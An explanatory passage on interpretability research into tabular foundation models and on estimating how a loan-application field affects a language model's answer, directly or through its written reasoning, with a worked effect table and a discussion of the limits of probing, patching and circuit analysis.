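Researchers can test tabular foundation models such as TabPFN on artificial data for which the correct method is known. Aßmann did this in *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects* with ConTextTab, a model that keeps a separate representation for each cell. The labelled points had two columns, and a straight line separated the classes. The ideal method finds the line's direction n and threshold θ, then computes x · n − θ for a new point x. If n = (0.6, 0.8) and θ = 1, the result for the point (2, 1) is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, so the point lies on the positive side.

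Patching indicated that ConTextTab does something very similar. In the first layer, attention across rows extracts n and θ from the labelled points. Attention across columns then gradually computes the new point's position relative to the line, and the last three of the twelve layers account for 59% of the measured effect. This is close to a full account of a prediction from a table, but it covers only the case of two columns and one simple rule.

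The results for TabPFN are more fragmentary. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found intermediate values of a calculation in the model's activations. Its probes for a formula's coefficients worked within one set of labelled rows but failed on others. A probe that finds the weight of income in one lender's table might therefore fail when the lender replaces the example borrowers.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) tested TabPFN on artificial data from 300 simple linear systems with known causes and found that attention in the model's later layers distinguished direct causes of the label from other columns. This result is weak evidence about whether the model could identify the causes of default among real borrowers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) switched off attention heads in TabPFN-2.5 and found one that mattered far more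 than the others on both of its artificial datasets, although the layer where it mattered most differed between them.

### Reasoning text between a field and the answer

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, part of the computation takes place in readable text. The applicant's income can then affect the answer by changing the written reasoning, or it can affect the answer directly, because the model still has access to the prompt when it answers.

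Let Y(x, r) be the probability of yes when the prompt contains the income x and the reasoning text r, and let R(x) be a text that the model writes for that income. For a change from x to x′, the total effect is

E[Y(x′, R(x′))] − E[Y(x, R(x))],

where E is the average over many sampled texts. The direct effect keeps the original reasoning and changes only the prompt:

E[Y(x′, R(x))] − E[Y(x, R(x))].

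The effect through the text does the reverse, combining the original prompt with reasoning written for the new income. To estimate all three, the lender samples texts for both incomes, attaches each text to both prompts and records the probability of yes. Suppose the averages are as follows:

| | Reasoning written for 42,000 | Reasoning written for 65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 42,000 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
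| Prompt with 65,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The total effect is +0.08, the direct effect is +0.02 and the effect through the reasoning text is +0.05. The remaining 0.01 arises only when income and the reasoning text change together. In this example, most of income's influence passes through the reasoning text.

Estimating the total effect takes many reasoning texts, because the probability of yes after finished reasoning is often close to 0 or 1 and so varies a lot between texts. The lender needs about 310 texts for each income to distinguish an effect of 0.08 from zero at two standard errors. The direct effect takes fewer, because the lender compares the two prompts with the same text, which cancels most of the variation. The lender also needs a model that accepts reasoning text written in another run, which is easiest with open weights.

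A low direct effect can be hard to interpret. If the prompt gives an income of 65,000 but the reasoning discusses 42,000, the result partly reflects which figure the model follows. This problem does not arise for a field that the reasoning never mentions, such as the two years in the job. If changing that line in the prompt changes the answer while the reasoning text stays fixed, the field has an effect that the reasoning omits.

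A direct effect of zero still would not prove that the reasoning is complete. A short time in the job could make the model write more pessimistic reasoning that mentions only income and debt. The text would then carry all of job tenure's influence without mentioning it, so a reader could detect that influence only from the total effect.

Published estimates of these effects for the fields of a table are hard to find, but Wang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They compared models' attention when giving the final answer, with and without prior reasoning. After reasoning, the models paid more attention to the table in the earliest layers and slightly less in the middle and late ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later layers can use the relevant values already in the reasoning text. Because the models still attend to the table, its fields may affect the answer directly, but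 measuring this would require changing the table while keeping the reasoning text the same.

### Limits of the internal methods

Every internal method covers only part of a model. A probe tests for one quantity at one place, and an attribution graph describes one prompt. If a graph's readable features account for 60% of the influence on "Yes" and its error nodes for 40%, that 40% remains unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the multi-layer perceptrons but not the attention heads, although models relied heavily on attention to find a cell in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

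Results also depend on which units a researcher changes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shuffled the labels of the example rows given to TabPFN, which reduced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497. Copying in all the activations of a single block from an undisturbed run restored accuracy to 0.874, whether the block was early, middle or late. If a patch replaces everything that later layers receive, the rest of the run must match the undisturbed one, so the test can't show where in the model a computation happens.

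Smaller units bring other difficulties. Aßmann found that all twelve heads helped extract the boundary and none was dispensable, so studying only the few strongest would have given an incomplete account. Sparse autoencoder features may be easier to name, but Xie and Al-Moubayed found that SHAP scores for these features predicted their measured effects poorly.

Several accounts can fit the same evidence equally well. Researchers often look for a circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines this as the smallest part of the network that explains its behaviour on a task. Suppose heads A and B both pass the applicant's income to head C, and either one is enough. A and C together then reproduce the output of 0.52, and so do B and C. Both pairs are minimal circuits, and choosing one hides the model's backup. Switching off A alone would change nothing, which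 could suggest that A plays no part.

Testing every connection would reveal more, but Hanna and colleagues point out that this scales poorly with model size. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 500,000 possible connections between heads in different layers, and each test takes another run of the model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate.

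The evidence on tables also comes mostly from tasks unlike lending. Zhang and colleagues filled their tables with random values, Sasaki and colleagues compared two quantities at a time, and Aßmann used two columns. Wang and colleagues used real tables, but their models answered questions about the contents rather than predicting an outcome. Retrieving a cell or checking a statement often requires only a few values, while a repayment score for one of the LendingClub loans may draw on all 21 fields.
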